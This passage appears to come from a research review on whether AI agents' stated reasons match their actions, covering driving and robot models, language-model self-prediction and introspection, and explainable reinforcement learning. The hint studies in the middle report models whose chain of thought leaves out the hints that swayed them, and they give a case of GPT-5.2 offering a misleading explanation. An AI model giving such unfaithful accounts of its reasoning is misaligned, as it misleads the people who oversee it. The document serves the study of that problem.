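The researchers then replaced ORION's text with a reason for braking that it had written at another moment, which shortened its predicted path over the next three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened the path by 0.43 metres, and repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. The text influenced ORION's path, but the meaning of the text did not seem to matter.

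The meaning of the inserted text affected Alpamayo 1.5's path. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened its two-second path by 0.35 metres and text about a stopped car shortened it by 0.39 metres, while an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Reinserting the model's own text did not change the path, so the insertion procedure did not cause these effects. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the effects may be larger than on real roads, because the simulator's images differ from those Alpamayo was trained on and may have given it less information.

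Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found a similar split using recordings of real driving. They deleted each model's reason or had a language model rewrite its decision, so that "nudge right" became "nudge left". They measured how far the path moved on average and subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. They also blanked the cameras to compare the size of the effects. They checked which side the path ended on in scenes where the unedited reason named a direction.

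| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Stated direction followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA nearly always went in the direction it had stated, but removing its text affected it more than reversing the stated decision did. It also receives a driving instruction, which could produce both the stated direction and the turn. For the Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted the actual direction no better than chance. However, the end of the path is a rough measure of the direction these models took, because a car that swings left around a truck and returns to its lane may finish on either side.

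Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason changed the car's path barely more than paraphrasing it did. Substituting a contrary reason can change the path, but on average its own stated reason seems to add little to what the model already gets from the images. An experiment that replaces the reason therefore shows that it can affect the action, but not how much it contributed on an ordinary drive.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to erase the object that each reason had named. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, so they did depend on the scene. But the planned path did not always change to match. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its stated move from right to left but planned almost the same path as before.

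An earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), proposed that such reasoning is a by-product of training. It found that driving models planned almost as well without reasoning text, but much worse without information about the car's motion and route. Manalu and colleagues point out that the study compares models trained in different ways, so it cannot show whether any one model's planned path depends on the reasoning that model writes.

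### Correcting a wrong reason

If an agent's stated reason influences its action, correcting the reason should improve the action. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe such a correction in *When Reasoning Helps Action*. Alpamayo 1.5 was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow but planned to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers substituted a reason that mentioned the arrow, the car slowed towards a stop.

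They then trained a second model to detect when Alpamayo's reasons were going wrong and steer the wording as it was generated, without changing Alpamayo itself. The share of correct reasons, as judged by another AI model, rose from 76% to 90%. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the share with a collision fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 drives, the fall from 16.2% to 15.3% was not statistically significant.

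The same treatment made DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, more accurate at stating whether the gripper was holding something (90% correct, up from 69%), but the robot still completed about 78% of its tasks. When the model wrote that it intended to grasp or release, the gripper moved accordingly 9% of the time, moved the opposite way 15% of the time and barely moved the other 76%. The gripper may sometimes have stayed still because it was already in the right position, but that would not explain why it moved the opposite way more often than the intended way. In a further test of 100 episodes, the robot succeeded 86 times with the model's own text, 90 times with gibberish and 91 times with no text, and the differences were not significant.

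Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, reached a different result with DeepThinkVLA. They changed the object named in the instruction, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box", and success at the original task fell by about 86 percentage points. They then kept the altered instruction but gave the robot the reasoning it would have written from the original one, which recovered 47.8 of the lost points.

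The two results are easier to reconcile given what the robot could rely on besides its reasoning text. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, so the robot could find its goal there and ignore the reasoning text. Trinh and colleagues used ten tasks set in a single scene, where the images fit every goal and only the reasoning text still named the right one.

This resolves only part of the conflict. Trinh and colleagues also corrupted the reasoning while leaving the instruction correct, and success fell by 20.8 points, whereas Karnik and colleagues saw no loss when they altered the objects named in the text. The two studies used different tasks and edits, and Trinh and colleagues found that the damage was mostly in tasks where language alone determines the goal. A finding that a robot "follows its reasoning" may therefore hold only for some sets of tasks.

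### Training words and actions to match

Developers can reward a model when its words and actions agree. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning with such a reward improved consistency by 37%. Manalu and colleagues describe the released Alpamayo-R1 as trained without reinforcement learning and Alpamayo 1.5 as trained with it. By their measurements, the newer model is more sensitive to the meaning of its text but no better at going in the direction it states. Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the greater sensitivity, since Nguyen and colleagues report that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

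Foutter and colleagues reward a driving model for consistency across several stages of its output. The model describes the scene, justifies a move, names the move and plans a path. A smaller model, trained on judgements by Google's Gemini, makes five consistency checks, including whether the description fits the images and whether the path fits the justification. After training with this reward, 61% of outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The model trained for consistency had a slightly larger average path error, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17.

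Gemini also judged the final outputs, so part of the gain may reflect the model learning to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limit, which is that a model can pass every check without using its words to compute its path. To test for practical benefits, they added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model responded appropriately in both words and path in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes.

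Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, enforce agreement between a robot's written plan and its actions while it is working. In one example, the robot's plan is to pick up the soup, but its arm reaches for the cream cheese. Their program samples several action sequences for each plan, simulates the outcomes and uses a vision-language model to choose the sequence whose outcome best fits the plan. This raised task success by 8% in familiar situations and by up to 15% over earlier methods when the robot had to combine skills in new ways.

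With this program in place, the words help determine what the robot does, because a different plan would lead to a different choice among the candidates. But this effect depends on the simulator and the outside model, so it does not explain why the robot's own network proposed reaching for the cream cheese. The program also makes the robot more likely to carry out a wrong plan.

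## Whether language-model agents know their own policies

When a language model chooses the actions, the model is the policy. The state is the text it has received, and the action is what it writes next, such as an answer, a command or a move in a game. A person can ask it in plain language when it would take a particular action, or why it just took one, and it will almost always give a fluent answer. That fluency is weak evidence that the model knows its own policy, because it learned to write from text full of people explaining themselves.

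### Three tests for a self-report

A valid self-report has to match the model's behaviour and depend on the model's own state, so that the report changes if the policy changes. It should also be more accurate than what an outsider could infer from the same evidence. Suppose a model that usually takes the riskier of two bets describes itself as a risk-taker. The description is accurate only by luck if the model would have written the same thing before it acquired the habit. Asking the model adds no information if someone would reach the same conclusion from a list of its bets.

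Philosophers call this advantage over outsiders privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger. People know whether they are hungry without watching themselves, while others have to infer it from their faces, words or physical measurements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) hypothesizes that a suitably prompted language model can likewise draw on internal computations that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour.

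Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* for a stricter condition, under which a report counts as introspection only if it comes from a representation *about* the model's internal state. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. Its reports would often be right, but the model would not be monitoring itself by this standard. The distinction matters for claims about self-awareness, but someone who only wants to know when an agent moves left could rely on a similar rule if it was accurate.

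### Predicting its own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) directly compared models' predictions of their own behavior with outsiders' predictions. In one task, a model continues an unfinished phrase such as "Near the summits of Mount". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask what the second character of its response would be. If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". In other tasks, they ask whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. The model has to reply without writing out any reasoning.

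Before fine-tuning (further training), the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

They also trained other models on the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o's behavior correctly 36.6% of the time, compared with 49.4% for GPT-4o itself. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

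The researchers tested whether the predictions depended on the model's current state. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

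Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, internally working out the answer they would give and then identifying the property in question. That would explain why the models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a story is too long to work out in one step. It would also limit what the result means for "why" questions, because a model can find the "u" by computing "Fuji" without any information about what made it choose "Fuji".

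### Describing a learned habit

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour without telling them which tendency they were learning, then asked them about that general tendency. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one such model, asked to describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, replied "Risk-seeking".

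*Emergent Introspective Awareness* treats this as proof of privileged access. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Self-Interpretability*. The training that made the model seek risk may also have made it describe itself as risk-seeking, without the description being based on that habit.

In a follow-up by Wang and colleagues, the model could still report the habit when it had learned it only through a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to its internal activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* takes this as further evidence of introspection. But one vector could push the model towards both risky bets and words about risk, in which case its reports would match its behaviour even if neither depended on the other.

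The model also has no advantage over an outsider in naming the habit, because anyone who read the training examples could name it. Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection excludes facts that a stronger model could work out from the same training data. Asking the model may still be worthwhile if nobody has read the data, or if nobody expected the data to teach a habit.

### From a vacuum cleaner to a score

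A one-word answer such as "risk-seeking" is easy to get right by chance. Plunkett and colleagues asked for numbers instead. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom shops for one kind of thing. Jason Bourne, for instance, chooses between central vacuum systems that differ in five features. For each feature, the researchers drew a random weight wᵢ between −100 and 100. The character always prefers the option with the higher score:

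score = Σᵢ wᵢoᵢ

Here oᵢ is the option's value on feature i, rescaled so that features with different units can be compared. The two systems below come from the paper, but the weights and rescaled differences are made up for illustration.

| Feature | System A | System B | Rescaled difference (A − B) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction (air watts) | 597 | 926 | −0.5 | 40 | −20 |
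| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | +0.2 | 60 | +12 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | +0.4 | −50 | −20 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | +0.4 | 80 | +32 |
| Filtration (%) | 97 | 95 | +0.2 | 10 | +2 |
| Total | | | | | +6 |

This Bourne chooses system A. He likes noise and dislikes a large dirt container, so common sense would not reveal his weights.

Each model trained on 50 choices per character, or 5,000 in all. The examples showed the options and the choice but never the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each feature swayed it. These estimates of the learned weights correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

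In a new conversation, the model saw two vacuum systems and had to report, from −100 to 100, how heavily it had weighted each feature, without revealing its decision. The researchers averaged the answers over ten prompts per character, then correlated the reported weights with the learned ones across all characters and features. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o, which leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained, and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the same models scored 0.10 and −0.01, so the accuracy came from what they had learned.

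The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The scores rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Training also improved reports about preferences that the models had never learned from examples, such as Jean Valjean's taste in cereal. For 100 new characters with such preferences, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.40 to 0.70. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation measured in people is about 0.80.

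Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to state the weights as well as use them. The models were also speaking for a character, so they may have learned facts about Jason Bourne rather than about their own decisions, as an observer might after watching him make 50 purchases. The researchers did not train a second model on the same choices to see whether it could report the weights as well.

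### The smallest change that would alter the answer

Researchers can ask a language model to name a state in which it would act differently, instead of using a program to search for one. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models this way on three prediction tasks. In one task, the model was given a house's area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and judged whether the house cost more than $1.5 million. The researchers asked the model to judge all 1,600 possible houses, so they knew exactly which changes to a house would change its verdict.

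They then asked each model to revise a house so that it would have given the opposite verdict. A revision is valid if the model does give the opposite verdict when it sees the revised house in a new conversation. To measure whether the revision was larger than necessary, the researchers calculated its excess distance:

excess distance = d(original, revision) − d(original, nearest house with the opposite verdict)

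The distance d between two houses is the average difference across their features, with each difference measured as a share of that feature's range. Suppose a house has 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and adding 500 square feet would change the verdict. That change has a distance of about 0.01. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.64 and the excess is 0.63. OpenAI's o3 proposed this largest house in 46% of the cases where it had to make a house expensive enough to change the verdict.

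Such answers are valid but reveal little about where the model's decision changes. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. In an income-prediction task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the models found the smallest change 15% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning, the model never tried to predict its own verdict and treated the task as a question about some other model. Telling it to predict itself raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Unstable verdicts were not the main cause, since 91% of the invalid revisions the researchers checked stayed invalid under 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the problem for the reasoning models, which could identify the nearest of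 four houses at least 98% of the time.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

A model may describe a habit correctly and still be wrong about what caused a particular choice. For example, a model that correctly describes itself as risk-seeking may cite that tendency to explain a bet it took because of the order in which the options appeared.

Researchers often look for the cause of a model's choice by planting a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If the model answers B with the hint and C without it, the hint changed the answer. The hint resembles the lamp in the modified cart-pole task, because the model can rely on it while explaining its answer only in terms of the substance of the question.

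Chen and colleagues (2025) checked whether models mentioned such hints in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports acknowledgment rates as low as 25% for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures are for models current in early 2025.

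Plunkett and colleagues point out that such tests measure what a model mentions unprompted, which may be less than it could report if asked. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B questions with a hint and asked it directly whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. The hint changed the answer in about half of the questions, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. It got both parts right in 8.9% of cases. After training on examples of its own behaviour, it got both right in 83.4%. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same examples, got both right in 58.1%.

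### When an outsider does as well

Other experiments have found no advantage for the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one by Song and colleagues, who asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked another model's.

Another case concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, later work found that the model's answer followed the style of the sentence, which any reader can judge, rather than the actual setting.

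Singh and colleagues found a similar shortcut in an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B had learned to predict labels calculated from its own internal activations, which looked like access to its internal state. But simple classifiers given only the input words did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always guessing the more common label.

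Singh and colleagues also re-examined Lindsey's "thought injection" experiments, in which Claude models sometimes noticed that a researcher had added a concept to their activations. They could not test those Claude models, so they used open ones. They added trials in which, instead of an injection, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections too, and could not reliably tell injections from prompts when offered both options, so the models may have detected only that something was unusual.

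*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) moves from planted hints to behaviour that arises in ordinary use. The paper describes a program that looks for odd responses and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. After the program renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

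The researchers trained models to predict whether such edits would change their behaviour. The models improved considerably, even on prompts from a different source and on planted hints, which their training had not targeted. But after Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on data about each other, each predicted the other as accurately as it predicted itself. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on these models and saw only the conversation, did about as well as the trained models it was compared with.

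| What the model has to predict | Model | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of another model with the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A property of its short answer (Binder and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| A property of its short answer (Binder and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Whether a hint or a challenge would sway it (Binder and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% |
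| Whether its answer would change without a hint, and to what (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Whether an edit would change its behaviour (Karvonen and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Self-simulation could explain much of this pattern. In Li and colleagues' test, a model can work out what it would say without the hint by answering the question itself, which another model can't do for it. Simulation helps less in predicting whether an edit would change a long response. That requires knowing which parts of the prompt influence the model, and an outsider can learn this equally well from examples. This explanation fits the results, but none of the experiments tested it directly.

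### Explanations that help an observer

An explanation can be useful even if it gives the model little advantage over outsiders. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict a model's other decisions. Their 18 models included GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its verdict. Another language model then predicts the verdict on a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

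gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is measured as a share of the largest possible increase in accuracy, so a rise from 72% to 80% is a gain of 8/28, or about 29%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37% for the 18 models, on 7,000 pairs of cases. They varied by subject, averaging 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same verdict. The original explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But the replacement models were explaining their own verdicts and had not studied the original model, so this was an easier test than Binder and colleagues'. The replacements also delivered 88% to 95% of the original gain, so most of the benefit came from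 reasons that any capable model might give for the same verdict.

About 6% to 15% of the listed models' explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observer models made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although an observer who believed its explanation would have expected the car to go straight.

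Training models to write better explanations has had mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the explanations their program had produced. The new explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the behaviour. Answering yes or no about a proposed cause seems easier to learn than finding the cause.

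### Reports that keep up with the policy

A model that has learned to explain itself may go on describing its old policy after further training has changed it. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this by training Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while discouraging that behaviour from changing:

minimise (error in explanations) + λ · D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

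Here π₀ is the original model and π is the model in training, with the same D_KL penalty as in COUNTERPOL. The model's behaviour still changed slightly. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for judgements of people's conduct and 63% for refusals of requests. The model had never received an example that described the new behaviour. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the behaviour changed more and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

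The researchers also copied internal activations from one run of the model into another and measured the effects on its answer and its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the answer and the explanation rely on some of the same computation. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes shared computation as a criterion for introspection because a researcher can check it without interpreting the model's report. However, a high correlation is weaker evidence of sharing than it looks, because both outputs depend on the same question, and even the model whose explanations lagged behind reached 0.53.

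### Whether reinforcement learning changes the reports

The experiments on self-prediction, risk-seeking and choice weights all trained the models to imitate examples. Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes instead, so a model may learn a habit without training on any example chosen to teach that habit.

The evidence on how reinforcement learning affects self-reports is indirect. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that three models trained with reinforcement learning to reason described the influence of hints much more reliably than models without such training. The two groups differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause. Chua and Evans also found signs that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, make its explanations less faithful. *Lie to Me* reports that in Chen and colleagues'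 experiments, rewarding correct outcomes made models somewhat more likely to acknowledge hints, but the improvement soon levelled off.

In the study of house prices and incomes, Mayne and colleagues found that models trained to reason were no better at naming the smallest change that would alter their answer. They argue that common training methods, including reinforcement learning, never reward a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation. In a 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues examined successive versions of Olmo 3 and found that explanations may become more faithful during post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Post-training can combine several methods, so this result does not show the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

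Guo and colleagues report that explanations can track changes in behaviour when a model learns to explain itself alongside its other training. A more direct test would use reinforcement learning to teach a model a new habit, question the model before and after, and compare its answers with those of a second model trained on records of the same behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not specifically reward a model for passing this test. In the cart-pole task, an agent that wrote an explanation with every push would earn the same reward whether its explanations were right or wrong.

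## Checking the answers against the agent and with people

Researchers can check an explanation by comparing it with what the agent does, or by testing whether it helps people understand the agent. An explanation may pass one check and fail the other. A table of the agent's action in every state would be accurate but useless to a reader, while "I push left when the pole is falling left" is easy to understand but may be wrong. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found no consensus on how to measure explainability.

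### Predicting the agent's next action

The simplest test of fidelity treats the explanation as a rule and counts how often it predicts the agent's action. For an explanation E, a policy π and N test states s,

fidelity = (number of states where E(s) = π(s)) / N

The test states should be new, because a decision tree with a separate branch for every recorded state would score 100% on those states by memorising them. *Why? Why not? When?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2022) presents PolicyExplainer, which answers questions from a decision tree fitted to the policy. The tree matches the agent in at least 99% of the states used to build it. That test is reasonable for a taxi task with only 500 possible states, but less reassuring for an agent that recommends HIV drugs from six measurements of a patient, because the 568 states used there cannot cover every patient.

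Even new states usually come from the same kind of run. *CausalXRL* (2026) describes causal models that predict the behaviour of trained agents, including one for the cart-pole task, from 200 recorded episodes. The models are meant to match the policy's behaviour in such episodes, not to recover its internal reasoning. A test on such episodes could not detect that an agent was following the lamp.

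### High agreement and rare states

Suppose a surrogate for the cart-pole agent considers only which way the pole is falling, and a researcher tests it on 10,000 new states.

| Position of the cart | States | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the edges | 9,800 | 9,700 | 99% |
| Near an edge | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| All states | 10,000 | 9,740 | 97.4% |

The high overall figure can overstate how well the surrogate predicts the agent in the cases people ask about. People tend to ask "why" when an agent surprises them, for example by pushing right under a pole that is falling left, and this agent does that near the left-hand edge. If half of their questions concern the edges, the surrogate predicts the agent's action correctly in only about 59% of the cases they ask about.

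If a car drives straight on in 95% of states, a rule that always predicts driving straight on has a fidelity of 95%, even though it is wrong whenever the car turns. Reporting fidelity separately for different groups of states would expose this problem. It also helps to compare an explanation's fidelity with that of a simple baseline like this rule.

### Building a second agent from the explanation

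Agreement in single states is also weak evidence about whole runs, because one different push changes every state that follows. At 97.4% agreement, a run of 200 steps contains about five disagreements on average. The agent might recover from all of them or drop the pole after the first. Terra and colleagues' rules matched the agent in 73% of states but earned only 17% of the highest reward.

Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning*, tested an explanation by having a second agent act on it. They rebuilt Hayes and Shah's method for the cart-pole task and recorded 2,000 runs of each trained agent in a policy graph. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) defines such a graph by two sets of probabilities: P(a | s), the chance that the agent takes action a in state s, and P(s′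 | a, s), the chance that this leads to state s′. In the cart-pole study, each state is a combination of predicates. At every step, the second agent looks up the answer to "What will you do in this state?" and takes that action.

With the original ten predicates, the second agent often dropped the pole or ran off the track. The researchers suspected that the predicates could not describe a pole that leans but stays steady because the cart is moving underneath it. Reading the generated sentences had not revealed this gap. After the researchers added two predicates for a "stuck" pole, the second agent performed well.

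The published definitions count a pole as "stuck" only if its turning speed is exactly zero. This almost never happens in the simulation, so the program must have used a slightly different definition, probably one that allowed some tolerance.

Climent and colleagues then compared five ways of choosing each push, using 105 agents trained for different lengths of time. A run succeeded if it lasted 200 steps.

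| How each push was chosen | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| By the original agent | 78.65% |
| By the agent built from the graph | 78.16% |
| By one of those two, at random | 72.95% |
| By the original agent or a random push, at random | 5.54% |
| Always at random | 0.00% |

The mixtures test whether the two policies are compatible. The original agent could not recover when about half the pushes in a run were random, but it did well when the graph chose those pushes instead. The mixture of agent and graph still succeeded less often than either policy alone, so the two sometimes interfered with each other.

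The two agents differed more in individual runs than in the totals. When both started from the same conditions, the correlation between their cart movements was only 0.26. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph roughly describes the agent's general strategy but may not explain every instance precisely.

The graph could also outperform the agent it described. For agents trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps, the graph succeeded in more than 80% of runs, and the original agents succeeded in fewer. The graph used the most frequent action in each state, which probably removed some of the agents' occasional mistakes. If so, an engineer could not use the graph to find those mistakes.

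*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) replaces hand-written predicates with groups of states in which the agent behaves similarly, but the gap between general and individual behaviour remains. If the results of actions are partly random, the probability of moving from one group to another is an average that may not be exact for any particular state.

### Testing a "because"

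A second agent can reproduce the first one's behaviour without sharing its reasons. To test a reason, a researcher has to change the supposed cause. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, applied this idea to explanations based on saliency maps. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of the claims sought to explain an agent's behaviour, and only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some of the claims were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

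Atrey and colleagues recommend putting each claim in a fixed form: certain things on the screen are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A well-known claim is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. In the recommended form, the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and the agent therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel.

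The researchers tested the claim in Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets them edit the game itself and then draws the matching screen. This avoids the unnatural images that come from blurring or masking pixels. They moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways, including the tunnel. If the bright patch on the map meant that the agent recognised tunnels, it should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right.

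The result undermines the inference from the map, but it does not show that the agent never aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues measured how salient the tunnel was, not where the agent sent the ball. The agent may also have learned to aim at tunnels only where they usually form.

In Amidar, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to track its route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. The rewards changed under all four edits, often because the agent died early, so the score did affect its play. But the saliency maps hardly changed, even when the agent's performance did. The maps correctly pointed to the score but could not show how the agent used it.

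The same approach can test the answer "because the cart is at the far left". A researcher could take 200 states in which the program gave this answer, move the cart to the centre and keep the other three numbers the same. If the agent now pushes left in 190 of them, the position made the difference in 95% of cases. If it pushes left in only ten, the answer is usually wrong.

Atrey and colleagues warn against "fat-hand" interventions, which are edits that change something relevant besides the intended cause. Tilting the pole in the task with the lamp would be one, because the simulator would change the lamp too.

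### When only the frequency needs explaining

Some questions have no answer at the level of a single action, such as why the music recommender plays *The Final Countdown* for a tenth of all requests. For such questions, Rachum and colleagues define a behaviour measure as any function m that assigns a number to a policy, with a higher number meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For the recommender, it could be

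m(π) = average of π(*The Final Countdown* | s) over a fixed set of requests s

This comes to 0.1 for the faulty recommender. The question "Why does it play this song so often?" becomes "Why is m(π) so high?" Computing m requires only the action probabilities, not a simulation.

A contrastive behaviour measure subtracts one probability from another. It can compare two actions in one state, as in the earlier example of left and right, or one action in two states:

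m(π) = π(left | s₁) − π(left | s₂)

If the agent pushes left with probability 0.88 in s₁ and 0.10 in s₂, the value is 0.78. Averages can show a habit that is not visible in any single push. Suppose the agent pushes right with probability 0.53 and left with 0.47 in states where the pole is almost upright. The average difference is only 0.06, but it could explain why the cart drifts to the right.

Ordinary fidelity tests can miss such habits. Suppose a recommender gives *The Final Countdown* a 10% chance on every request and every other song a smaller chance. A surrogate that keeps only the most likely action will play it every time. A behaviour measure of how often the song is played would expose the error, since it would be 1 for the surrogate and 0.1 for the recommender.

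Someone still has to choose the states. Rachum and colleagues give the example of measuring how readily a car overtakes. If the measure uses only states where the next car is 20 metres ahead, a policy that prefers to pull out at 10 metres will score low. To measure risky driving on a simulated highway, they hand-picked six situations in which the agent had steered or accelerated into a crash. The paper proposes a way to formulate questions about behaviour but does not implement a method for answering them.

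### What to measure in people

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey that found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers. Many user studies ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation or how well they think they understand the agent. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that such ratings measure people's opinions, not whether the explanation helps them do anything. The ratings may also depend on who takes part and how the researchers word the questions.

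They recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation:

| What the person does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Predicts the agent's next action | The action may be easy to guess, and one action reveals little about a long task |
| Picks the agent's overall goal from a list | Researchers must train several agents with different rewards |
| Predicts the agent's next sub-goal | Nobody has an agreed definition of a sub-goal |
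| Picks a change to the state that would alter the action | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Completes a task with the agent | People may succeed without any explanation |

The choice of measure restricts which explanations researchers can test. For instance, if participants have to predict the agent's next action, the explanation cannot mention that action. Gyevnar and Towers also advise including a group that receives no explanation, as the StarCraft II study did, to show how much people can guess.

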